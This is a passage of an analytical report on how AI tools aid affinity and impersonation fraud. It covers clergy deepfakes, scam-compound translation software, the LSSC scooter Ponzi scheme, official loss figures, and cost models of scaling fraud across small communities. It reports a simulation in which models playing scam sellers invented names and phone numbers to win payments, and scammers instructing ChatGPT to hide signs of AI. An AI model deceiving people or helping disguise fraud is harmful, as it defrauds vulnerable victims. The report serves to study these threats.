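Father Mike Schmitz, an American Catholic priest whose podcast has more than a million followers, warned them in November 2025 about AI-generated videos of himself. Some used apocalyptic language or promised spiritual protection, according to Zeale's *AI deepfakes are targeting elderly Catholics*, and others asked for donations. KnowBe4's *AI Deepfakes Are Impersonating Religious Figures to Solicit Donations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 WIRED found several of the fake accounts still active on TikTok, where they came up in searches for Schmitz's name. How much his followers lost is unknown. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Impersonate U.S. Pastors to Scam Churchgoers*, a software-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions financial loss but gives no amount.

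Jennifer LeClaire leads a nondenominational church in Davie, Florida, and has nearly 600,000 followers on YouTube. According to the Miami Herald's *Scamming the faithful*, a man named Sergio, who followed her prayer broadcasts on Facebook, wrote to her demanding a phone call and prophetic counseling that he believed she had promised him. In fact, he had seen a deepfake in which she seemed to address him personally from her home. The Miami Herald's *The newest church scam* adds that he had paid for what he thought was one-on-one spiritual counseling. LeClaire never found out how much he paid.

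Calling the supposed sender is the simplest defense against impersonation, and it failed here. Sergio was in touch with the real LeClaire, but she couldn't convince him that the video was fake. He apparently knew her only through a screen, so he had no more reason to believe her than the video.

The fake LeClaire had told Sergio, "Cheer up and let's get more better in Christ Jesus together." LeClaire thought the bad grammar gave the video away, and that Sergio may have missed it because English isn't his first language. AI copied LeClaire's face and voice, but a person probably wrote the script, since a good language model would have corrected the mistakes.

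Father Rafael Capó, a Miami priest with more than 112,000 Instagram followers, has dealt with hundreds of fake profiles over the years. Scammers used AI to create one of them and wrote to his followers, often asking for money for an invented ministry. He told the Miami Herald that the scams decreased after social media platforms began using stronger checks to secure his real profile.

Security Management's *Troublesome Tithes* lists similar warnings from faith leaders in Alabama, Florida, Missouri, Nebraska and New York, and from a megachurch in the Philippines. Followers find the fakes hard to spot partly because many real pastors also ask for donations online. Other fakes seem to have little to do with fraud, such as a widely shared video of Pope Leo XIV praising the military leader of Burkina Faso, which looks more like propaganda.

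Scammers usually impersonate pastors with large online followings, according to VICE's *Deepfake AI Pastors Are Scamming Churchgoers*. That makes sense, because scammers need recordings to copy and followers who have never met the preacher, and a village priest with 200 parishioners has neither.

Scammers were impersonating clergy long before deepfakes. Christopher Benek, a Miami pastor who studies religion and technology, told the Miami Herald that pastors had the same problem with phishing emails in the early 2000s. In a warning that didn't mention AI, Action Fraud, the British police's reporting center, said victims of a WhatsApp impersonation scam often belonged to large groups, including church and prayer groups. Nobody has counted these scams consistently enough to show how much AI has added to them.

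An Indian case comes closer to affinity fraud because the victim thought she was investing. Between February and April 2025, a 57-year-old woman in Bengaluru lost 3.75 crore rupees (about $425,000) after seeing a deepfake of the spiritual leader Sadhguru Jaggi Vasudev promoting a trading platform. The fraudsters gave her a fake trading app and lessons over Zoom, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Retired Bengaluru Woman Duped of Rs 3.75 crore Via AI Deepfake*. The AI Incident Database's *Sadhguru Jaggi Vasudev* says they also showed her fabricated profits, and she realized it was a fraud only when she couldn't withdraw her money. But it isn't clear that she followed Sadhguru. The News Minute's *Bengaluru woman loses Rs 3.75 cr to scamsters* says she told police that she hadn't known about deepfakes of celebrities. If she trusted him only as a celebrity, this was an ordinary fake endorsement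 rather than affinity fraud.

### Translation tools in scam compounds

Language models play a larger part in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT itself. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines software that other companies built on language models and that workers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. Di Girolamo did the study with the Associated Press for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates security issues.

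One program, KT Smart Translation, runs alongside 14 social media and messaging platforms and uses four translation services, including ChatGPT, that together cover more than 100 languages. A scam worker can write in one language while the target reads another, and a Chinese-speaking supervisor can have the whole conversation translated into Chinese. A scam compound can therefore approach people even if nobody there speaks their language.

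The program also includes a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps workers stay in character. Workers can give it information about a profession, which it stores and uses to suggest replies. A worker with little schooling might then pass for an engineer. Di Girolamo doesn't describe workers using it to pass for fellow believers or countrymen, though they presumably could.

His evidence shows what the software can do, but not how well it works or against whom. He couldn't tell exactly which models one of the other programs used because its code was encrypted, and its maker, 007TG, shut down in December 2025. The figure of 100 languages doesn't measure translation quality. An Amharic translation might be good enough to arrange a chat about cryptocurrency but not to fool an Ethiopian deacon about who wrote it.

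### What the AI companies have seen

AI companies can see what fraudsters type into their models, which victims and regulators can't. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes reports on the operations it shuts down. In *Scam operations* (2025), it concluded that most of the scammers were fitting AI into their existing methods rather than inventing new ones, and that most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

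Most of these operations chose their targets by country, sex or circumstances, and none was built around a religion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service for Indonesian men, in which a chatbot acted as receptionist before human workers took over, and a network of fake law firms that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) ran romance, investment and gambling scams, impersonated the police, and may have been in contact with hundreds of targets.

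Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported similar cases. In one, scammers used Claude to turn clumsy English into native-sounding English for a fake recruitment scheme aimed mainly at Eastern Europe, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Anthropic (2025) also described a romance-scam bot on Telegram. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped non-native English speakers write to victims in the United States, Japan and Korea, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*.

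Each company sees only its own customers, so a fraudster who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer wouldn't appear in any of these reports. The companies also choose which cases to publish, so the lack of congregations in OpenAI's examples doesn't prove that nobody has targeted one.

One case involves particular diasporas. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks and then charged them to continue. Its operators wrote in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate conversations into English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. They encouraged recruits to bring in others and sometimes suggested hosting dinners. In some messages, they claimed to be from the Lightning Shared Scooter Company, or LSSC.

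### A scooter scheme in the African diaspora

LSSC was a Ponzi scheme that told investors they were buying electric scooters in Asian cities and would earn rent from them. The scooters didn't exist, but every weekday investors opened an app, pressed a button to rent them out and watched their earnings grow. For *How a Fake Scooter Company Used AI to Defraud African Migrants*, Isilow (2025) investigated LSSC partly by posing as an investor.

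Friends and relatives did much of the recruiting. LSSC paid recruiters 17% of a $960 deposit (about $163) and 20% of a $125,000 deposit ($25,000). Esther Ashukuru, who lives in Goma in the Democratic Republic of Congo, heard about LSSC from a family friend in the United States. She persuaded her reluctant husband to invest $10,000 from the sale of their land. They withdrew $6,000 in June 2025, took this as proof that the company was sound, and put the money back in. About three weeks later they couldn't withdraw anything, and her husband eventually asked her to leave their home.

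Other victims included a nursing assistant in Buffalo who invested $12,000 of her life savings. By late August 2025, complaints had come from 20 US states and three Canadian provinces, with losses of $1,000 to $55,000, according to The Watonga Republican's *Pyramid Scheme Dressed as Scooter Investment*.

The total investors paid is uncertain. LSSC claimed 50,000 users, and WSOC-TV's *Investors cry foul, investigators look into scooter company* cites an SEC filing that reported about $49 million on the trading platform investors apparently used. If 50,000 people had each bought the cheapest scooter, they would have paid $48 million. But many paid far more than the cheapest scooter's price, so either the company exaggerated its membership or the platform held only part of the money.

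The evidence for AI's role is strongest for the translation, because OpenAI saw the requests, although it didn't independently verify what kind of business LSSC was. One investor suspected that "Mia," an assistant in the chat groups, was a bot because she answered almost instantly in faultless English, Swahili and French. That is plausible but unproven. A supposed deepfake of Sean Spicer, a former White House press secretary, was probably a real video. Isilow notes that it seems to come from Cameo, which sells personal video messages from celebrities, and that Spicer appears to think LSSC is a man.

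LSSC is still the closest recorded case to an affinity fraud that relied on a language model. Its operators were outsiders, like those in an endorsed scheme, but they won over ordinary members of families and immigrant communities rather than one respected leader. The model let the operators talk to people in Swahili and Kinyarwanda. Those people then persuaded their own relatives, so the operators didn't need to be able to pass for members.

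Fraudsters had done something similar without language models. According to Christianity Today, promoters of OneCoin, a fake cryptocurrency, got permission to pitch it to members of the Samoa Worship Centre before Samoa banned it in May 2018. They needed access to the church, but not software to speak to its members. LSSC might also have found bilingual recruiters, but it would have had to pay them and trust them with more of the operation.

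### What the official figures count

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. This was the center's first annual report with figures on AI, so there is no earlier year to compare.

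| AI-related complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Charity | 19 | $0.5 million | $28,000 |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $39,900 |

Investment fraud accounts for about a fifth of the AI-related complaints but 71% of the money lost. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints and suffered 39% of the losses. A few very large losses may raise the averages a good deal.

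These figures include only cases in which the complainant mentioned AI. The FBI counted $8.6 billion in total investment fraud reported to IC3, so AI-related complaints made up about 7% of it. The FBI takes the gap as evidence that many victims don't realize AI was involved. That's probably true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because many of the other cases may not have involved AI.

Victims are also more likely to notice some uses of AI than others. Odd blinking can make a video look fake, but a well-translated message gives little sign that AI was involved. The count therefore probably misses a larger share of language model use than of deepfakes. Errors in the other direction are also possible, as the Spicer video suggests.

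The figures also don't show how many of these cases were affinity frauds. The FBI sorts complaints into 26 types of crime, such as investment, extortion and charity, none of which indicates whether the victim and the fraudster belonged to the same community. If a woman reported losing her savings to an LSSC recruiter from her church, her complaint would probably be filed under "investment" with thousands of others. Someone defrauded in person by a deacon might not think to report it to an internet crime center at all.

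The FBI received only 19 AI-related charity complaints from the whole country, though a follower who sent money to a fake pastor's ministry might well choose that category. Capó alone has dealt with hundreds of fake profiles, so either few people pay or few of those who pay complain to the FBI.

Data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has the same problem. Di Girolamo cites the FTC's totals for reported fraud losses, which rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. The National Consumers League (2025) breaks down what appear to be the 2024 losses, including $5.7 billion from investment scams and $2.95 billion from impostor scams, but neither category separates fraud by strangers from fraud by members of the victim's own community.

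AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?* describes Microsoft researchers' analysis of 531,000 reports to AARP and the Better Business Bureau. Reports that victims identified as involving AI rose 20-fold between 2023 and 2025, although people also became much more aware of AI in those years. Among the impostor scams reported to AARP in 2025, about 20,400 involved fake businesses or officials and only 700 involved fake relatives, so few impostors pretend to be someone the victim knows, at least in what victims report.

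### Gifts and life savings

| | Faked American clergy | LSSC | Insider schemes charged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the trust | A preacher's copied face and voice | Friends and relatives | The defendant's own place in the community |
| What the fraudster asked for | Donations or fees | Investments and new recruits | Investments |
| Known losses | No amounts known | $1,000 to $55,000 per complaint | $4.5 million from at least 23 people; about $16 million from more than 200 |
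| Apparent use of AI | Video and voice | Translation, possibly chat replies | None reported |

The table leaves out the third case charged in 2026, the case of pastor Cristian Popescu, because the number of alleged victims isn't known. The other two cases come to at most about $196,000 and $80,000 per investor. The sum for a fake counseling session is unknown but probably much smaller.

The difference comes from the offer as much as from the technology. An investment can appear to grow, which encourages the victim to put in more and gives her something to tell her friends, whereas a donation ends when the donor pays. Sergio had no reason to bring anyone else to his counselor, so the scam's recruitment rate was close to zero. The Bengaluru case shows that a copy of a spiritual leader can also draw someone into a large investment, but it had only one reported victim.

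### Rare, undetected or new

LSSC is the only clear case on record of a Ponzi scheme that used a language model to exploit a close-knit community. Such schemes may be rare, their use of AI may have gone unnoticed, or they may be too recent to have collapsed.

The lack of known cases is partly due to how recent any such schemes would be. If schemes surface at a steady rate, and half surface within 3.1 years (the median in Deason and colleagues' sample), about 36% of those that began in December 2024 would have surfaced by December 2026. The sample contained roughly two religious or ethnic schemes a year. If two schemes began in December 2024, the chance that neither would have surfaced by December 2026 is about 41%. If ten began, the chance that none would have surfaced is about 1%.

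So the courts could easily have missed a normal year's schemes, even if all of them used AI, but a fivefold increase should by now be adding to the number of cases, even if no complaint mentioned AI. The estimate is rough and somewhat too optimistic about detection, because Deason and colleagues could study only the schemes that the SEC caught.

Online schemes come to light sooner. One investor had joined LSSC by January 2024, German regulators warned about it in June 2025, and by mid-August a manager was telling investors that their funds were frozen. If fraudsters were running dozens of schemes like it in immigrant communities, regulators would probably have issued many more warnings, but they might not have known that AI was involved. LSSC's investors saw messages in Swahili, and only OpenAI could see that ChatGPT had translated them. Some scammers also try to hide their use of AI. OpenAI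 found Cambodian operators telling the model to remove long dashes from its writing because readers had started to treat them as a sign of AI.

It is hard to tell whether insiders who defraud their own communities rarely use AI or use it without being noticed. A trusted member of a congregation may not bother with a language model, and if he did use one to invent monthly statements, his investors would see the statements but not how he made them.

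## Whether AI lowers the cost

A language model can save a fraudster labor only on work he would otherwise do himself. In an affinity fraud, he earns a trusted place in the group and persuades the first investors, who then persuade most of the others. How much labor a model saves him depends on how he divides his time between earning that trust and persuading those first investors.

### Hours per victim

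Let E be the entry cost in hours, s the number of people the fraudster persuades himself, and c the hours he spends on each of them. His labor comes to E + cs. Let m be the recruitment rate, and suppose it is below 1. His s direct recruits bring in ms more people, who bring in m²s, and each round is smaller than the one before. The total number of victims is

s + ms + m²s + … = s/(1 − m).

Dividing his labor by the number of victims gives

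labor per victim = (1 − m)(E/s + c).

For each person he persuades directly, the fraudster bears the cost of persuading that person plus a share of his entry cost. When members recruit others, his average cost per victim falls, because he does no work for the victims they bring in.

In an invented example, a newcomer spends 1,000 hours becoming trusted in a congregation, about ten hours a week for two years. He then spends 20 hours on each of 15 people, and each victim brings in 0.9 more on average (m = 0.9). He ends up with 150 victims for 1,300 hours of work.

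| What a model cuts | Hours spent on entry | Hours spent persuading 15 people | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | – |
| c, by 90% | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 21% |
| E, by 90% | 100 | 300 | 400 | 69% |
| Both, by 90% | 100 | 30 | 130 | 90% |

Even a model that did all the persuading for nothing would save this man only 23% of his time.

In romance-baiting there is no group to enter, and victims rarely recruit anyone. With E and m both zero, labor per victim is c, so cutting c by 90% saves 90% of the labor. The real saving may be a little lower, because only 87% of the staff in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described did outreach and trust-building. A model that cut only that work by 90% would save 78% of the labor, still nearly four times the saving in the congregation.

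The formula holds only when m is below 1, but the recruitment rate can exceed 1 for a while, as it did among WinCapita's early members. A scheme then grows until it runs out of people, time or money. The average recruitment rate of a finished scheme is always below 1, so the formula describes it correctly, but it can't be used to predict how large a growing scheme will get.

### How the answer changes with E and m

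The next table keeps the number of victims at 150 and c at 20 hours, and varies the rest.

| Illustrative case | E (hours) | m | People persuaded directly | Hours per victim | Saved by cutting c 90% | Saved by cutting E 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 0 | 0 | 150 | 20.0 | 90% | 0% |
| Newcomer, no recruiting by members | 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 26.7 | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Newcomer, some recruiting | 1,000 | 0.5 | 75 | 16.7 | 54% | 36% |
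| Newcomer, heavy recruiting | 1,000 | 0.9 | 15 | 8.7 | 21% | 69% |
| Easily entered group, heavy recruiting | 200 | 0.9 | 15 | 3.3 | 54% | 36% |
| Insider, heavy recruiting | 0 | 0.9 | 15 | 2.0 | 90% | 0% |

The more the members recruit, the less a fraudster gains from using a model to persuade people, because he has fewer people to persuade himself. A model saves the insider 270 of his 300 hours, but those hours are spread over a scheme that may last for years. Even without software, he spends only two hours per victim, which is what a romance-baiter would spend after a model had cut the time spent on conversation by 90%.

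Small changes in m matter more than large changes in c. If m rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the newcomer gets about 188 victims in the same 1,300 hours, and his labor per victim falls by 20%, about as much as if he cut c by 90%. A model that helped members answer their friends' doubts could therefore be more useful to him than one that talked to members on his behalf, as long as the group had enough people left to recruit.

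### Why most people were not worth targeting

Security researchers have long asked why criminals don't attack everyone online. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares attackers who send everybody the same thing with attackers who work on each target individually. When the number of targets doubles, the first kind of attacker's costs rise to much less than twice as much, while the second kind's costs double.

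Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage labor on each person could reach 386 people for the same money. That is about 900,000 times fewer people, so to earn as much as the spammer, the attacker has to succeed far more often or take far more from each victim. Personal attention raises the success rate, but only from 16% to 72% in the phishing experiment that Herley cites. The attacker therefore has to pick people who are visibly much richer than average, and Herley concludes that most people escape harm because attacking them would earn too little to justify an hour of work.

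He estimated that tailoring the spam would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts the cost of generating a tailored email with a language model at $0.002 to $0.004. That is 100 to 200 times what that spammer could afford, but trivial for anyone who hopes to take thousands of dollars from each victim. Cheap AI conversation therefore makes it worthwhile for investment fraudsters to give people of ordinary means individual attention, though perhaps not for sellers of dubious pills.

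Affinity fraudsters had already partly solved this problem. If the newcomer in the example persuades 30 people instead of 15, he doubles his victims but adds only 23% to his labor. Within one group, his labor grows much more slowly than his number of victims, as a spammer's does. But the next congregation requires another 1,000 hours. For affinity fraud, the important question is therefore whether AI reduces the labor needed to enter a second group.

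### Why scammers sounded ridiculous

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at the labor that begins when someone replies. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, and most of the people who reply never pay. Let G be the scammer's net gain from someone who pays, C the cost of corresponding with someone who doesn't, and d the share of repliers who would pay. Answering everyone is profitable only if

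d > C/(G + C).

An outlandish story about stolen millions in Nigeria drives away most of the people who would later have backed out, which raises d, the share of viable victims, among those who reply. A more plausible email would bring more replies but less profit.

Suppose corresponding with each person who replies costs a scammer $100 in labor, and each victim who pays is worth $9,900. He breaks even if one replier in 100 pays. If a language model cuts the cost to $1, he needs only about one in 10,000. He can then afford to correspond with many doubters, so he no longer needs a ridiculous story to screen them out, and cautious people lose a useful warning sign.

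The same paper explains why small communities had some protection. Herley imagined a scammer who can only guess who will pay, and who stops approaching people when the wasted attempts cost more than the successes bring in. With one large pool of potential victims, the most profitable strategy reached 34% of them. When Herley split the pool into 20 categories, each needing its own approach, the most profitable strategy reached only 2%, because potential victims were rarer in each category and finding them wasted more effort.

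Cheaper conversation can undo this. In Herley's model, the best strategy depends on d and on the ratio of C to G, and making victims 20 times rarer has almost the same effect as making each attempt 20 times more expensive. A language model that cut the cost of an attempt to a twentieth would bring the share back to about 34%. Close-knit communities may never have had the full protection. Herley's scammer has to search a whole population for victims, but a scammer can find a congregation by its name, its meeting place and often its public Facebook page.

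### What an AI-run scam costs

The most direct estimate comes from a simulation of a small scam. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten current models played a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for the delivery fee in advance, while other copies of the same models played the buyers. The buyer sent money in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. All 1,200 cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment, and each fee was $35 or $70.

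The 61% success rate is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, since the buyers had instructions to want the furniture and knew that they were in a simulation. But even if real people paid a thousandth as often, the scammer would spend about $25 per payment, which is less than the smaller fee. The estimate covers only the conversation, and Squire notes that a real scam also needs a listing, an account that the platform doesn't delete, and a way to move the money.

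Buyers who wanted proof of a findable person behind the offer, such as a full name or a phone number, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Several models persuaded some of these buyers by inventing a name or number. All 33 phone numbers were fictional, but buyers couldn't discover this because the simulation didn't allow phone calls. A member of a real community could call the number or ask others about the seller's family.

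*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment, estimates the profit from such attacks. Researching a target and writing an email took about 34 minutes by hand, while the automated system did it for about four cents. The paper assumes that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful attack, a rate borrowed from legitimate marketing, and that each success earns $136. On Russian wages, an expert working by hand would earn $2 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while someone running the automated system would earn $95 an hour more.

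That leaves out the cost of building the system, which took about 260 hours, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. With that included, the attacker had to email 10,213 people to break even, or 2,859 with a higher success rate and 54,123 with a lower one. Most congregations have far fewer than 10,213 members. But the break-even number falls in proportion to the building cost, and current models can do much of the programming. If they cut that cost by 90%, the attacker would need to email about 1,000 people, or three to four congregations of 300.

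Evidence from real scams is harder to interpret. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee by an executive at Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, compares scams that had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools with scams that had no visible payments to such sellers. The tools included face-swapping software as well as language models.

| | Paid AI sellers | No visible payment |
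|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Burns Koven infers that AI helps scammers manage more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first claim better than the second. Operations with AI had about nine times the daily revenue and nine times the daily transfers of those without, or roughly $135 per transfer in both groups, so they seem to have received more payments rather than bigger ones. AI may not have caused that difference, because large, professional gangs are the most likely to buy tools of any kind. In the same testimony, scams that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much money as ordinary scams, and the accounts are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject,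 because it sells software for tracing scams.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* cites the blockchain company TRM Labs, which recorded an almost 500% rise in AI-enabled scam activity in a year. Such counts depend on how often investigators recognize AI, so some of the rise may come from better detection.

All these estimates concern frauds that take fairly little from each payment, so whether they are worth running depends on the cost of labor. A typical affinity fraud takes much more from each victim. The median investor in Deason and colleagues' sample put in about $87,700 and the median fraudster kept 13.2%, or very roughly $11,600 per investor. The newcomer in the example spends 8.7 hours per victim, worth about $300 at the average American wage. Eliminating all that labor would raise his profit by less than 3%.

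So the labor required can't be what stops most people from running affinity frauds. Conscience, fear of prison and the lack of a group that trusts them must matter far more. Saving hours could still let a willing fraudster run more schemes. At 2,000 hours a year, the newcomer can start about three schemes every two years. Cutting c by 90% would raise that to about two a year, cutting E by 90% to five, and cutting both to fifteen.

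### How AI could scale affinity fraud

The best argument that it will concerns groups that meet online. If members know one another mainly through messages, a fraudster can join with a persona that a model writes and maintains. If entering such a group takes him 10 hours of supervising the model, he then spends 2 hours on each of 3 people, and m is only 0.5, he gets six victims for 16 hours of work. One such scheme yields little, but a hundred would produce 600 victims for 1,600 hours, four times as many as the newcomer got from his congregation for about the same effort.

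*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about hacking. Adapting an attack to each target took human effort, so attackers have had to choose between broad attacks on millions of people and deep attacks on a few. A program with 10,000 users takes less effort to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly ignored small programs. The paper predicts that language models will make them worth attacking. Small communities are similar. An outsider needs about as long to learn the language and customs of a diaspora of 5,000 people as those of a diaspora of 500,000, and until recently only the larger one was likely to be worth the effort. A model that already writes the language removes most of that work, as ChatGPT did when it translated for LSSC, the fake scooter company.

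Spreading a fraud over many groups may also hide it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, a scheme with 150 victims would almost certainly draw at least one complaint, while one with 15 would have a 48% chance of drawing none. Ten of the small schemes would together draw about seven complaints, as many as the large one, but from unrelated people in different places. Members of close-knit groups probably complain even less often than the victims surveyed.

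### What could stop it

The opposing argument is that members already recruit one another for free, so a model can't do that work more cheaply. Most of the work left to the fraudster is gaining entry, which in many communities means showing up in person over a long period. A model can't shorten two years of attending the same church. The fraudsters best placed to exploit such a community are its own members, who have almost none of this work left to do.

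Mistakes also do a fraudster more harm in a close-knit community, because one clumsy message to the wrong person in a congregation can alert everybody. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's errors hardly matter to a hacker, because if 10% of his attacks fail, he loses only 10% of the value. That holds when the targets are computers that don't warn one another. A fraudster who runs a hundred groups through the same model is also likely to repeat the same mistakes in many of them.

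Large operations are also easier to spot. Herley (2016) observes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that mass attacks alert defenders and attract competing criminals, and in Deason and colleagues' sample, schemes that advertised in the mass media lasted about 40% less time. Private conversations are less visible than newspaper advertisements, but a hundred groups that use the same website, company name and bank account can be linked to one another. The fraudster can change all of these for each group, but then he has to pay for a hundred sets.

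Moving the money may be the tightest limit on scaling affinity fraud. Banks can often reverse a transfer once they learn of a fraud, so Herley thinks the supply of "mules", the people who pass stolen money on, limits the theft of bank passwords more than the supply of passwords does. Victims of affinity fraud pay willingly and may not complain for years, which gives the fraudster more time to move the money. But a foreign operator with a false identity still needs accounts that pass a bank's checks, or victims willing to pay in cryptocurrency, whereas an insider can use an ordinary business account in his own name.

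### The assumption that decides it

The two arguments differ most over whether a group will invest with someone none of its members has met. If it will, entry can take 10 hours, and the hundred small schemes described above take 1,600 hours in total. If members insist on knowing the promoter in person, entry still takes 1,000 hours, and the same schemes take 100,600 hours, or about 168 hours per victim. Conversation accounts for only 600 of those hours, so improving it can't make up the difference.

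The known cases suggest that some groups will invest with someone they have never met. LSSC's investors put in their savings without knowing who ran the company, because a cousin or a family friend had already invested, and most of WinCapita's members knew its founder only through a website and email. In both schemes people had met their recruiter, and that was enough. So vouching may still have to happen in person, but an honest member whom a stranger has persuaded can do it.

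The fraud therefore depends on the first member recruited in each group, and nobody has measured how often a stranger succeeds with that person. LSSC shows that a stranger can succeed, but the groups that turned its operators away filed no complaints, so they can't be counted. If one approach in ten produces a member who recruits others, a fraudster with a language model could work through hundreds of communities in a year. If only one in a thousand does, each success would take about a thousand approaches, and he may run out of communities.

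## Which communities are most exposed

Records of past affinity frauds show where schemes have clustered, but they also reflect where investigators looked and which victims complained. Utah has the worst reputation for affinity fraud of any American state, and members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints are by far its largest religious group.

### Utah's Ponzi schemes

Deason and colleagues sorted the Ponzi and pyramid schemes in their sample by the state where the SEC first went to court. Utah had 16, or 5.59 per million residents, compared with about 1.2 nationally. Washington, D.C., had a higher rate, 7.91, but only five schemes. Colorado (2.49) and Florida (2.26) ranked next after Utah.

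Some of Utah's lead comes from where the SEC has offices. Deason and colleagues found that states with an SEC office had about 4.6 times as many schemes as states without one, after adjusting for population, income, education, policing and other traits. Offices probably uncover more of the fraud near them, although the SEC may also open offices where fraud is common. Utah had a regional office that served no other state, according to the Deseret News. But the office can't explain the whole gap. The other ten places with an SEC office had about 1.8 schemes per million residents, and at that rate Utah would have had five schemes rather than 16.

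The state figures don't separate schemes that exploited a shared religion from those that didn't. Nationally, the SEC mentioned a common religion in 39 schemes. If all 11 of Utah's extra schemes involved a common religion, a state with less than 1% of the population would account for more than a quarter of those 39. That is possible, but the state figures can't confirm it.

The evidence that Ponzi schemes are more likely in states where people are more trusting is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main model, the link with trust has a p-value of 0.13, so chance would produce a link this strong about one time in eight. The link is significant at the usual 5% level in only one of four other models. The trust measure comes from a survey that asked whether most people can be trusted and whether they try to be fair. Members of a close-knit community might answer no to both questions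 and still trust one another.

States with more religious adherents had fewer schemes than other states of the same population. In the main model, each additional million adherents was associated with about 22% fewer schemes, though the other models gave weaker results. This seems to conflict with the survey experiment in which religious people were more willing to invest with a fellow churchgoer. Both findings could be true if the structure of a religious group matters more than the number of believers. A million Latter-day Saints in one state, with many relatives and former congregations in common, are much closer to being a single network than a million believers in thousands of unconnected churches.

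Ponzitracker's database shows a larger gap between Utah and other states than the SEC cases do. It lists 42 Utah schemes between 2008 and 2018. The Deseret News reports a Salt Lake City lawyer's calculation that this was 13.5 per million people, against 5.1 in Florida, the next highest state. Utah's rate is more than twice the one Deason and colleagues found, over less than half the time. The database covers cases from any authority, and its period includes the financial crisis, when many schemes collapsed.

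*Scams in Zion, Part III*, a post on the Latter-day Saint blog Times and Seasons, repeats the calculation with a later version of the same data. It finds one scheme per 70,247 people in Utah and one per 117,663 in second-placed Nevada. Utah's rate is about 1.7 times the next state's in this calculation and 2.6 times in the earlier one.

The blogger also searched the news for church leaders among the promoters and found five bishops, who each lead a congregation, and two stake presidents, who each oversee several congregations. He had expected more, given how often people talk about bishops running Ponzi schemes.

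A promoter can use other people's standing in a church as well as his own. Federal prosecutors said Rick Koerber took $100 million from investors, many of them fellow Latter-day Saints. One victim told the court that Koerber had used "neighborhood friends, political figures and religious leaders" to gain people's trust. Koerber also stressed his own positions in the church.

### Fewer reports, larger losses

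Utah looks much safer on broader measures of fraud. In *Scams in Zion, Part I* (Times and Seasons, 2022), the same blogger compared the number of Latter-day Saints in each American county with the frauds police recorded there in 2010. Counties with more Latter-day Saints had slightly less fraud, but the correlation was only −0.07, which explains about half a percent of the variation between counties. The analysis didn't adjust for income, age or city size.

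| Measure | Utah's rank per person |
|---|---|
| Ponzi and pyramid schemes the SEC prosecuted, 1988–2012 | 2nd, after Washington, D.C. |
| Ponzi schemes in Ponzitracker's database, 2008–2018 | 1st |
| Fraud and other reports to the FTC, 2017 | 44th |
| Fraud and other reports to the FTC, 2021 | 36th |
| Fraud reports to the FTC, 2025 | 38th of 51 |
| Older victims of cybercrime in FBI records, 2025 | 2nd, after Arizona |

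The 2017 rank comes from the FTC and the 2021 rank from Cache Valley Daily's *Security experts rank top 10 states most at risk for cyber crimes*. The 2025 rank is based on figures the consumer website All About Cookies took from FTC data. Utah had 906 fraud reports per 100,000 people that year, compared with 1,599 in Florida. Utah has an unusually large share of children, who rarely file reports, so its rate among adults is somewhat closer to other states' rates.

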